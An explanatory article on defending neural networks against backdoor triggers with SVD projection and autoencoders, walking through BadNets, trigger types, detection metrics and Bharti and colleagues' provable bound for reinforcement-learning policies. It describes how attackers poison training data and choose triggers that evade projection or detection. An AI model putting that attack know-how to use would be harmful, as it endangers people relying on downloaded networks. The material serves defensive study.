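# Autoencoders and singular value decomposition as defences against backdoor triggers in neural networks

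## What is a backdoor trigger, and what can clean inputs tell a defender?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a neural network during training. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the network does what the attacker wants. Researchers published the first backdoor attacks on deep networks in 2017. These attacks are a practical concern because training a large network is expensive, so many people use networks that somebody else has trained.

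Some defences use clean inputs, meaning inputs without a trigger. The defender collects a set of them and computes a compact description of what they have in common. The defender then either flags new inputs that do not fit the description or reconstructs every input from it, hoping to remove the trigger. The usual tools are singular value decomposition (SVD), a method from linear algebra, and the autoencoder, a type of neural network.

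*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving policy, a network that turns a car's camera images into driving actions. A user downloads the policy from a party she has no particular reason to trust. It drives the car normally until the attacker puts a particular sticker in the camera's view, and then it crashes the car.

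That car is hypothetical, but Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built something close to it in *BadNets*. They took a set of US traffic-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign-detection network on the mixture. Adding doctored examples to the training data in this way is called poisoning. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The team then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

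### Why testing on clean data misses the backdoor

The same network scored 89.3% on clean photographs, against 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor. A buyer would be unlikely to reject the network over that gap. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower.

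Training reduces the total error over clean and poisoned examples together, and the two groups hardly conflict because the trigger marks the poisoned ones, so a network can learn both. A test set of clean images measures only the error on clean examples. Even a million photographs without a yellow square would not show what the network does when one is present. Bharti and colleagues define a backdoored policy as one that agrees with the best policy on every state that clean driving can reach. Outside those states it may do almost anything, subject to a smoothness condition. Under that definition, no amount of clean testing can distinguish a backdoored policy from one without a backdoor.

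Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, point out two further difficulties. The buyer of a network has no clean copy to compare it with. All networks also make occasional mistakes, so if a test image happened to set off the backdoor, the wrong answer would probably pass for an ordinary error.

### What the defender has to work with

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. With full control, the attacker trains the network herself, choosing the data, labels and training procedure, and the user receives only the finished network. With partial control, an honest party trains the network, but the attacker can plant examples in the data, for instance by leaving them on the internet for someone to collect.

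An honest trainer who has collected a poisoned dataset has examples that contain the trigger, though she doesn't know which ones. She can search for a minority that looks different from the rest, remove it and train again. The user of a finished network has no triggered example until the attacker strikes. She also can't retrain the network from scratch, because she got it elsewhere for lack of data and computing power.

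A defender can often get clean inputs. In the driving example, the user test-drives the car for a few days inside an enclosed facility, where no one can plant stickers, and records what the camera sees. These recordings are her calibration data, the trusted inputs to which she fits an SVD or an autoencoder. They need no labels, which is an advantage because labelling inputs may be what she wanted the network for.

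The defender may not need to see inside the network either, because a defence that checks or rebuilds inputs can sit in front of it. Papers differ on what counts as black-box access. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can read the network's weights and internal activity, and black-box if she sees only inputs and outputs, though she may also have some clean data. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) call a defender who holds validation data gray-box, and keep "black-box" for someone who can only send queries to the network. Their defence meets this stricter definition and needs no clean samples. So does *ODPure* (2026), a defence for networks that locate objects in images.

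*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the field. It objects to defences that need clean *training* data, which a person who downloads a network rarely has, and suggests that requiring data from the same distribution is more realistic. The enclosed test drive only partly meets that requirement. If the facility has no rain or pedestrians, the calibration data will have none either, and a later image of a pedestrian in the rain may look as unusual to the defence as one containing a trigger.

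### Clean inputs fill little of the input space

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and so a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and photographs take up a tiny part of it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension of several image collections, which is roughly how many independent variables it takes to describe the images in them. The estimates are based on the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they range from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours are used. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they range from 7 to 13.

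These figures need some care. Pope and colleagues themselves describe the hypothesis that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface as controversial. *3L-D* (2026), which applies two such estimators to photographs taken in low light, warns that both are sensitive to noise and tend to underestimate in high dimensions. A low-dimensional surface also may not fit in a low-dimensional flat space. A wire coiled like a spring, for example, is one-dimensional, but no flat sheet contains it. Images may well depend on few variables but lie on a surface so curved that it extends in a great many directions. When Bharti and colleagues fitted a flat subspace to screens from the video game Breakout, they kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 dimensions.

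SVD and autoencoders use clean inputs differently. SVD takes a set of clean inputs and finds the directions in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. The defender keeps the leading directions, whose span is the clean subspace, and replaces each new input with the nearest point in that subspace, a step called projection. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal code, usually a layer with far fewer numbers than the input. Because it trains only on clean inputs, it learns to reproduce the features they contain. Unlike SVD, it can fit a curved surface. Bharti and colleagues describe their SVD as a special case of an autoencoder, which is correct in a specific mathematical sense.

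Attackers sometimes put a trigger outside the clean region on purpose. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues placed the trigger in the bottom right corner of the image after checking that this corner is always dark in clean images. Clean images don't vary there, so a bright pixel in the corner points in a direction absent from clean data. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a trigger from the same distribution as the legitimate inputs would turn up in ordinary testing and lower the network's accuracy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to pick something that clean data lack.

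The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a trigger must be strange. To survive testing, a trigger only has to be rare in the test data. It could combine two features that are each common but almost never occur together, and every part of such a trigger could lie within the range of clean inputs.

### Kinds of trigger

How well the shared idea works depends on the type of trigger. A patch trigger replaces a small block of pixels, like the yellow square on the stop sign. A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the image, making each affected pixel a weighted average of the original and the pattern. An input-specific trigger changes from one input to the next, so a defender has no fixed pattern to look for. An in-distribution trigger consists of features that clean inputs also contain.

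These categories overlap. Guo and colleagues describe an early attack on face recognition that blended a pair of black-framed glasses into photographs of faces. As a faint overlay, the glasses are unlike anything in a clean photograph. But the attack also works when someone wears real glasses, and if people with such glasses appear in the calibration data, the trigger is an ordinary feature of that data. Guo and colleagues also describe a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. The warp is the same every time, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image.

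### Detection and sanitisation are different jobs

Once the defender has a description of clean inputs, she can measure the residual, which is the distance between a new input and its projection or reconstruction. For detection, she raises an alarm when the residual is too large. She can also use sanitisation, which gives the network the projection or reconstruction instead of the original input, whether or not anything looked wrong.

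*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders for both detection and repair in a related problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs with small computed changes that fool a network with no backdoor. A detector rejects inputs far from the clean data, and a "reformer" moves nearby inputs closer to it.

SVD projection can remove a trigger even when the image's residual doesn't reveal it. Suppose clean images have residuals between 8 and 12, and an attacker takes one with a residual of 9 and adds a faint trigger of length 2 that lies entirely outside the clean subspace. The new residual can't exceed 11, so a detector that flags residuals above 12 would miss the trigger. Projecting the image onto the clean subspace would still remove it completely.

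Now suppose a stronger trigger of length 30, with a component of length 24 outside the subspace and one of length 18 inside it (the two are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to 900). Projection removes the outside component but leaves the inside one, which may be enough to set off the backdoor. The detector easily catches this trigger, though, because the residual is now at least 15, well above that of any clean image. If a trigger lies wholly inside the subspace, projection doesn't remove it and the detector doesn't catch it.

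Detectors and sanitisers also have different drawbacks. A detector leaves clean inputs unchanged, but it needs a threshold, and somebody has to decide what happens after an alarm. A spam filter can discard a suspicious message, but a moving car still has to respond to the road. A sanitiser always gives the network something to act on, but it alters every clean input a little, and the network may then do worse on them. Liu and colleagues tried an autoencoder as a sanitiser in 2017, in one of the first papers on backdoors.

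### Measuring success

Researchers judge sanitisation by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker intended. If a sign classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right and reads 855 of 900 triggered signs as speed limits, its clean accuracy and attack success rate are both 95%. With a sanitiser in front, it gets 930 clean images right and misreads 45 triggered signs as speed limits, so its clean accuracy falls to 93% and the attack success rate to 5%. The 900 triggered signs should include no genuine speed-limit signs, because reading those correctly would count as a successful attack.

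Neither number is much use alone. A network that gives random answers has a very low attack success rate if there are many classes. Abad and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that the defences with the lowest attack success rates against one hard trigger had reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. It's a bit alarming, then, that only 48% of the defences in their review from AI conferences, and 39% of those from security conferences, reported clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80% reported the attack success rate.

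The common measure for detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if four clean inputs have residuals 2, 3, 4 and 6, and two triggered inputs have residuals 5 and 7, the triggered input has the higher residual in seven of the eight pairs (the exception is 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

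The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. Triggers are presumably rare, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Consider a detector that catches 90% of triggers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, then among 100,000 inputs it would catch 9 of the 10 triggers and also flag about 1,000 clean inputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. On a camera that delivers 30 images a second, the same rate would produce a false alarm roughly every three seconds. The best detector that Liu and colleagues tested, which used decision trees rather than an autoencoder, caught 99.8% of triggers but raised a false alarm on 12.2% of clean digits.

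So a detector has to do well at false-alarm rates far below 1%, and the AUROC may not show whether it does. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input and can't tell the other 10% from clean ones. The second scores every triggered input above 95% of clean inputs but below the other 5%, which are unusual but harmless images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of triggered inputs and the second catches none.

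## In what sense is an SVD projection a linear autoencoder?

SVD projection is a linear autoencoder because it turns an input into a short code and back with two matrix multiplications. The defender computes the weights directly instead of training them. A linear autoencoder can also learn the same projection, but this depends on conditions that clean data sometimes fail to meet.

### Building the projection

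Suppose the defender has n clean inputs, each a list of D numbers. She averages them to get the mean μ, subtracts μ from every input, and writes the centred inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix S. SVD factors this matrix as

S = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and σᵢ²/n is the variance of the clean inputs along the i-th column of U. The defender keeps only the first d columns of U and doesn't need V. From here on, U means those d columns.

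For a new input x, the product Uᵀ(x − μ) is a list of d numbers, the coordinates of x within the clean subspace. Multiplying by U turns them back into D numbers, and adding the mean completes the projection:

P(x) = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ)

The residual is then ‖x − P(x)‖. Statisticians know this method as principal component analysis (PCA).

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) apply an SVD projection to the measurements that control software reads in a mobile-phone network. Each input contains 8 measurements at each of 20 successive moments, so D is 160. They fit the SVD to 2,048 clean inputs, keep 20 directions, and raise an alarm when an input's residual exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean residuals.

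If an attacker adds a trigger t to the input, the projection becomes P(x) + UUᵀt. The part of the trigger that survives is UUᵀt, whatever the input was. The off-subspace fraction measures how much of the trigger lies outside the clean subspace:

‖t − UUᵀt‖ / ‖t‖

Projection removes a trigger completely if this fraction is 1 and leaves it untouched if the fraction is 0. Values in between are easy to misread because a fraction of 0.8, for example, still leaves 60% of the trigger's length (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Uddin and colleagues call this ratio of lengths an energy fraction, but energy normally means squared length. By that measure, 64% of the trigger's energy in this example lies outside the subspace.

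### Three triggers in three dimensions

For example, clean inputs might have three coordinates, a mean of zero, and variances of 9, 4 and 0.01 along the three axes. With d = 2, the clean subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and projection sets the third coordinate to zero. If the third coordinate follows a normal distribution, 99% of clean residuals are below 0.26, so 0.26 can serve as the alarm threshold. The table shows the effect of adding three different triggers to the clean input (3, −2, 0.1).

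| Trigger | Off-subspace fraction | Input with trigger | Residual | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (3, −2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (3, −2, 0) |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | (3, −2, 5.1) | 5.1 | (3, −2, 0) |
| (3, 0, 4) | 0.8 | (6, −2, 4.1) | 4.1 | (6, −2, 0) |
| (4, 0, −0.1) | 0.025 | (7, −2, 0) | 0 | (7, −2, 0) |

The detector flags (0, 0, 5), and projection removes it. The detector also flags (3, 0, 4), but after projection the network would still receive an input whose first coordinate is 6 instead of 3. Projection leaves the trigger (4, 0, −0.1) almost unchanged, and the detector does not flag it. Its small third coordinate cancels the input's deviation from the plane, so the triggered input has a lower residual than the clean one. Uddin and colleagues also found lower average residuals for triggered inputs than for clean ones in one of their attacks.

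A first coordinate of 7 is still within the range of the clean data, since the standard deviation there is 3. But (3000, −2, 0) has a residual of zero too. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that for any SVD projection, there are points as far as you like from every clean input that the projection reproduces perfectly. This is because the residual measures only the distance to the plane, which extends forever beyond the patch where the clean data lie. A defender can partly fix this by also checking whether the d coordinates inside the subspace are in their usual range.

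### Why these directions are the best ones

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) shows how to find the matrix of rank d closest to a given matrix S, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The motivation came from psychology, where explaining people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors means approximating the table of scores by one of lower rank. The solution keeps the d largest singular values of S and sets the rest to zero. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, and it is unique unless the last value kept equals the first one discarded.

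Projecting every centred clean input produces this matrix, so no other d-dimensional subspace gives a smaller total squared residual on the calibration data. In the three-dimensional example, the average squared residual is 0.01. Keeping the first and third axes instead would raise it to 4. The theorem applies only to the clean inputs, though, and a subspace that reproduces them best may not be the best for removing a particular trigger.

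### From SVD to a trained network

A linear autoencoder has an encoder matrix B, which turns D numbers into d, and a decoder matrix A, which turns the d numbers back into D. For a centred input x the output is ABx, and training tries to minimise the sum of ‖x − ABx‖² over the clean inputs. The outputs all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, so by Eckart and Young's theorem they can't have a smaller total error than the SVD projection. Setting B = Uᵀ and A = U gives the SVD projection itself, and so achieves the minimum error.

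Bharti and colleagues call their SVD "a special case of autoencoder". As a claim about which maps an autoencoder can represent, this is always true, because every SVD projection is a linear autoencoder with particular weights. It is harder to say whether training a linear autoencoder produces the same projection.

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) shows that every minimum of the error has the same product, AB = UUᵀ, if the training inputs vary in every direction and the variances along the SVD directions are all different. Under these conditions, all other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which some change of weights reduces the error. In the example above, the first two of the three axes give the minimum, and the other two pairs of axes give saddle points. A network trained to a minimum also has the same residual as the SVD,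 because its error on a new input is the distance from that input to the subspace.

Baldi and Hornik's proof covers networks with one hidden layer. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that deeper linear networks have no false minima either. But deeper networks can have saddle points where the error doesn't curve downwards in any direction, and these may be harder to escape during training.

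### What the weights reveal

The minimum determines the product AB but not A and B separately. For any invertible d-by-d matrix C, replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B gives the same outputs. Baldi and Hornik expected training to settle on a C that looks random, so that the hidden units would contribute equally and none would match a single SVD direction. They suggest this is why researchers had missed the connection to PCA in earlier simulations.

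Later papers found ways to recover the directions themselves. Another researcher had reported that he recovered them from a trained linear autoencoder, which shouldn't happen given the freedom in C. It happened because his code used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves that with this penalty the encoder becomes the transpose of the decoder, and an SVD of the small decoder matrix then gives the directions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that a modified penalty aligns the individual weights with the directions, in order of variance.

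For a defence, it hardly matters which hidden unit represents what, because the reconstruction and the residual depend only on AB. Weight decay also shrinks the reconstruction, which does matter. A penalty of strength λ multiplies the reconstruction along the i-th direction by 1 − λ/σᵢ², and removes the direction altogether if σᵢ² is below λ. In one experiment, Kunin and colleagues used data with singular values from 1 to 20, a code of 10 units and λ = 10. The formula gives a factor of 0.975 for the strongest direction and about 0.917 for the tenth. Passing the output through the network again would shrink it further, so the map is no longer a projection.

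### When training gives the same projection

Training gives Bharti and colleagues' SVD projection if all of the following hold:

- The encoder and decoder are linear, and the code has d units.
- The loss is squared error, with no penalty on the weights.
- Training reaches the global minimum.
- The d-th singular value is strictly larger than the next one.
- The autoencoder and the SVD treat the mean in the same way.
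- The clean inputs vary in every direction.

The condition on the mean is easy to meet but easy to overlook. Bharti and colleagues' analysis assumes a zero mean, and their algorithm doesn't subtract the mean. The algorithm therefore corresponds to an autoencoder without bias terms, which are constants that a network adds to its layers. Kunin and colleagues show that adding biases is equivalent to centring the data first. Centring can change the result a lot. Suppose the clean inputs are points (10, y), where y has mean 0 and variance 1. With d = 1, an SVD of the centred data keeps the vertical direction and reproduces every point. Without centring, the SVD keeps the horizontal direction, because the points are all far from the origin in that direction, and it maps every point to (10, 0).

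The last condition is more troublesome, because attackers like to put triggers where clean inputs don't vary. In one of Bharti and colleagues' experiments, the network plays a boxing video game from 32 bytes of the game's memory. One byte is always zero in clean play, and the trigger sets it to 255. SVD projection resets that byte to zero and changes nothing else. A linear autoencoder may not do this. Because the byte is always zero during training, the error doesn't depend on the encoder weights attached to it, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values.

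Suppose the third coordinate in the three-dimensional example is instead always zero in clean inputs. The encoder computes two code numbers, x₁ + 0.5x₃ and x₂, and the decoder puts them back in the first two places. This autoencoder reproduces every clean input perfectly, so it is at the global minimum of the training error. But if an attacker adds (0, 0, 5), the output shifts by 2.5 along the first axis. Although the residual would easily reveal the trigger, a network that relies on the reconstruction gets an altered input, and the backdoor may respond to the alteration.

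Directions without variation are common, as in the dark corner of the handwritten digits in *BadNets*. They must exist whenever the defender has fewer calibration inputs than D, which is likely with photographs. Tying the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) studies such networks and shows that the initial weights can prevent gradient training from reaching the PCA solution. Weight decay fixes the problem in the boxing example because it pulls the unused weights to zero, though it also causes some shrinkage elsewhere. For a purely linear defence, computing the SVD is simpler.

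### What a nonlinear code adds

The reason to train a network instead of using SVD is that clean data may lie on a curve. Suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The variance is the same in every direction, so SVD does not single out any line, and neither d = 1 nor d = 2 gives the defender a useful projection. With d = 1, projection onto the horizontal axis sends the clean point (0, 1) to the centre of the circle and discards half the variance. With d = 2, the clean subspace is the whole plane, so the residual is always zero and the projection leaves every trigger unchanged.

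A nonlinear encoder can describe each point by its angle θ alone, and the decoder can return (cos θ, sin θ). If a trigger moves the clean point (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), the angle is still zero, so the autoencoder returns (1, 0). This removes the trigger, and the residual of 0.5 reveals it. But if the trigger moves (1, 0) along the circle to (0, 1), the result is another clean point, which both the autoencoder and the two-dimensional SVD reproduce with no residual.

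An ordinary neural network can't compute this code exactly. Its output changes continuously with its input, and a continuous one-number code must give the same number to some pair of opposite points on the circle. The decoder then returns the same point for both, and that point is at least a distance of 1 from one of them. Training can confine these large errors to a narrow gap in the circle, where clean inputs would cause false alarms. A two-number code avoids the gap, but it also lets the network copy every point in the plane, so something other than the code's size has to prevent that.

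SVD misses other structure besides curves. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that isn't among the directions of largest variance. A linear autoencoder doesn't find this direction even with unlimited data, but nonlinear ones can.

### Denoising and variational autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder gets an input with random noise added and has to reproduce the original. It can't succeed by copying its input, even with a large code, so it has to learn which variations are typical of clean data and which are typical of noise.

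Kunin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, show that adding noise in a linear autoencoder is on average equivalent to penalising the product AB. If the noise has variance s² in every direction, the best linear reconstruction multiplies the component along a direction with clean variance v by v/(v + s²). With variances 9, 4 and 0.01 and s² = 1, the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and about 0.01, even if the code has three units. The trigger (0, 0, 5) shrinks to a length of about 0.05, but (4, 0, −0.1) still shifts the first coordinate by 3.6. Noise also makes the unused byte in the boxing game vary during training, so the network learns to ignore it.

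In the nonlinear case, the ideal denoiser returns the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. This moves a point near the circle back towards it. At the centre, all clean points are equally likely, so their average is the centre itself, which isn't a clean input. A trigger may not resemble the training noise, so a network that denoises well may still fail to remove it. Uddin and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder with a 24-number code to compare with their SVD.

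A variational autoencoder replaces the fixed code with a probability distribution. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for every code number, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from this distribution. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty of (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2 for each code number, which grows as the distribution moves away from a standard normal. Training this way keeps the codes of clean inputs close to zero and makes neighbouring codes decode to similar inputs.

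The penalty can also serve as a second detection score. If s = 1, a code number with mean 0 has no penalty and one with mean 10 has a penalty of 50, so an input like (3000, −2, 0) could have a high penalty even if the decoder reproduced it well. This score would still miss a trigger that gives the input an ordinary code.

### What nonlinearity costs

SVD projection has three properties that a nonlinear autoencoder may lack. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, it never increases the distance between two inputs, and it leaves the same remainder of a trigger in every input. On the circle, even the ideal angle code lacks the last property. The trigger (0.5, 0) disappears when an attacker adds it to (1, 0). Added to (0, 1), it gives (0.5, 1), which the autoencoder maps to about (0.45, 0.89), roughly 27 degrees away from the original point. The residual is 0.5 in the first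 case and about 0.12 in the second. A nonlinear autoencoder therefore has no single off-subspace fraction for a trigger. *PCAE* (2026) similarly notes that, after nonlinear reconstruction, one can't divide the remaining variance among perpendicular directions of the input space as one can with PCA.

A nonlinear autoencoder is also not guaranteed to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes give a simple example in which the clean points lie along a diagonal line. A small network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can reproduce these points perfectly, but it then also reproduces points on the same diagonal at any distance beyond them. In experiments with synthetic two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes also found regions away from the training points that were reconstructed nearly perfectly.

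*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) reports the same problem with images. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros, with a code of 16 numbers, reconstructed some other digits with less error than it did about half of the test zeros. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but a person could easily have told the digits apart. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual inputs in reinforcement learning, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

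Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network learns to copy any input. Bouman and Heskes cite work showing that a sufficiently small code prevents this, but their synthetic experiments used a code of only one number, so a small code doesn't seem to be enough.

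## When does projecting onto a clean subspace provably disable a trigger?

Projection removes a trigger that lies wholly outside the clean subspace, but the network may still not work properly afterwards. Projection also alters clean inputs, and the defender can only estimate the subspace from a limited number of clean inputs. Bharti and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much these two errors can reduce the performance of a reinforcement-learning agent under attack.

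### States, policies and returns

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes a state, such as the D pixel values of a game screen, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, here the downloaded network, gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return of a game is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Bharti and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The value of a policy is its average return.

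In a small example from Bharti and colleagues, a single triggered observation reduces an agent's return from 99 to 1. The agent starts on a horizontal line and can go left or right. Going left earns nothing at first and then a reward of 1 at every later step, for a return of 99 if γ = 0.99. Going right earns 1 immediately and nothing after that. Clean play never leaves the line, so the attacker can train the policy to go right at some point above it without affecting clean play. When the game starts, the attacker shifts the agent's observation up to that point, and the agent goes right. Projecting the observation back onto the line would have prevented this.

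In this example, the attacker changes only what the agent observes. The agent's true position stays on the line, and the rewards depend on it. The theorem makes the same assumption.

### What the theorem assumes

Assume the clean states have mean zero. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be their variances along the SVD directions, and let P be the projection onto the first d of those directions. Bharti and colleagues weight the state at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the states after step 500 together have less than 1% of the total weight, so the late stages of a long game barely influence the clean subspace.

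The clean states must stay within some fixed distance C₀ of the clean subspace:

‖s − P(s)‖ ≤ C₀

The distribution must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are rare and its tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. A constant K measures how heavy the tails are. Both conditions are reasonable for pixels or bytes, whose values are bounded. C₀ doesn't appear in the final bound. The condition on it only ensures that clean play leaves some states unvisited, where the backdoor can go unnoticed.

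The policy must not change too abruptly between nearby states. For any two states s and s′,

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖₂

A policy is L-Lipschitz if the absolute differences between its action probabilities in any two states s and s′ add up to at most L times the distance between the states. The sum is 2 if the policy is certain to take one action in s and a different action in s′, so a trigger that changes s into s′ must then have a length of at least 2/L.

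Every trigger t must lie in the orthogonal complement of the clean subspace, the set of directions perpendicular to it, so that the projection P gives P(t) = 0. The attacker may choose a new trigger at each step based on everything that has happened, and individual triggers may be very large. But the average length of the states the agent perceives can't exceed a constant B.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the trigger lies in the orthogonal complement of the clean subspace. This is also the assumption an attacker is most likely to violate, and Bharti and colleagues list it among the limitations of their defence.

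### The algorithm

The defender builds the sanitiser in four steps:

1. Run the downloaded policy for n episodes (complete games) in an environment without triggers, and take one state from each.
2. Compute the matrix Σ̂ = (s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ)/n, which estimates the covariance of the clean states.
3. Find its eigenvectors, which are the SVD directions of the sample, and keep the d with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Û.
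4. From then on, give the policy ÛÛᵀs in place of each observed state s.

The proof requires independent samples, but successive screens of a game are nearly identical, so the algorithm takes only one screen from each episode. Bharti and colleagues found in experiments that roughly 2n correlated samples also worked.

### The bound

Let V* be the value of the best policy without an attack, which is also the value of the backdoored policy as long as no trigger appears. Let V be the value of the sanitised policy under attack. The theorem bounds the loss:

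V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

The expression with the square root is the approximation error. It comes from the clean variation that projection throws away, and more data can't reduce it. The estimation error ε comes from having a finite sample. The defender can choose ε and a failure probability δ, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ c · d B² L² K⁴ λ₁² (D + ln(2/δ)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

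Here c is a constant whose value Bharti and colleagues do not specify. The eigengap, g = λ_d − λ_{d+1}, is the difference between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the real defender with an imaginary one who knows the clean subspace exactly. The total loss V* − V is then the sum of three differences:

- the loss from exact projection when there is no attack
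- the further loss when an attacker adds triggers and the projection is still exact
- the further loss from using the estimated subspace instead of the exact one.

If the projection P is exact and maps the trigger t to zero, adding t to a state s does not change the policy's input, because P(s + t) = P(s) + P(t) = P(s). The policy therefore takes each action with the same probability with or without the trigger. This holds however large the trigger is and whenever the attacker adds it.

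The loss from exact projection without an attack is harder to work out. Bharti and colleagues use a standard result, the performance difference lemma, which compares the two policies at the states the original policy visits. The comparison at each state is how much better it would be to take the original policy's action once and then follow the projected policy than to follow the projected policy throughout. The discounted sum of these differences over all steps gives the total difference in value.

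A single difference is at most the change in the action probabilities times the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). By the Lipschitz condition, the change in probabilities is at most L‖s − P(s)‖. Over the clean states, the average of ‖s − P(s)‖² equals the discarded variance λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D, so the average of ‖s − P(s)‖ is at most its square root. Summing over the steps multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the approximation error.

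The same argument handles the estimated subspace. If P̂ is the estimated projection, the loss is at most

B L/(1 − γ)² · ‖P̂ − P‖

where ‖P̂ − P‖ is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. A small angle can matter if the trigger is large. For example, a tilt of one degree could let through up to 4.5 units of a trigger of length 255.

### Why the eigengap matters

The remaining task is to show that the estimated subspace is close to the true one. Bharti and colleagues use a version of the Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result on how eigenvectors move when a matrix changes slightly. The original theorem requires a gap between the true eigenvalues and the estimated ones. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced this with a gap between true eigenvalues only, which is easier to work with because it doesn't depend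 on the sample. Their version implies that the largest angle θ between the subspaces satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2√d · ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / g

where Σ is the true covariance matrix and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ measures the error in its estimate.

Yu and colleagues give an example of the harm a small gap can cause. In two dimensions, suppose the true variances are 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the gap is 2, and the defender keeps one direction. If the estimated variances are 1.99 and 2, the defender keeps the second axis instead of the first. The estimated subspace is perpendicular to the true one, although the error in the covariance is only about half the gap. A trigger along the second axis, which the correct projection would remove, reaches the policy unchanged, and the projection deletes the clean information along the first axis.

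With a large gap, the same kind of error does little harm. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the clean variances were 9, 4 and 0.01 and the defender kept the top two directions, so the gap is 4 − 0.01 = 3.99. An error of 0.05 in the covariance can tilt the plane by at most about two degrees. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to signal strength and the error in the matrix to noise.

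For sub-Gaussian data and large n, the error in the covariance is at most a constant times K²λ₁√((D + ln(2/δ))/n). Combining this with the bound on the angle gives the required sample size. Because the error bound shrinks as 1/√n, halving ε requires four times as many samples, and so does halving the gap.

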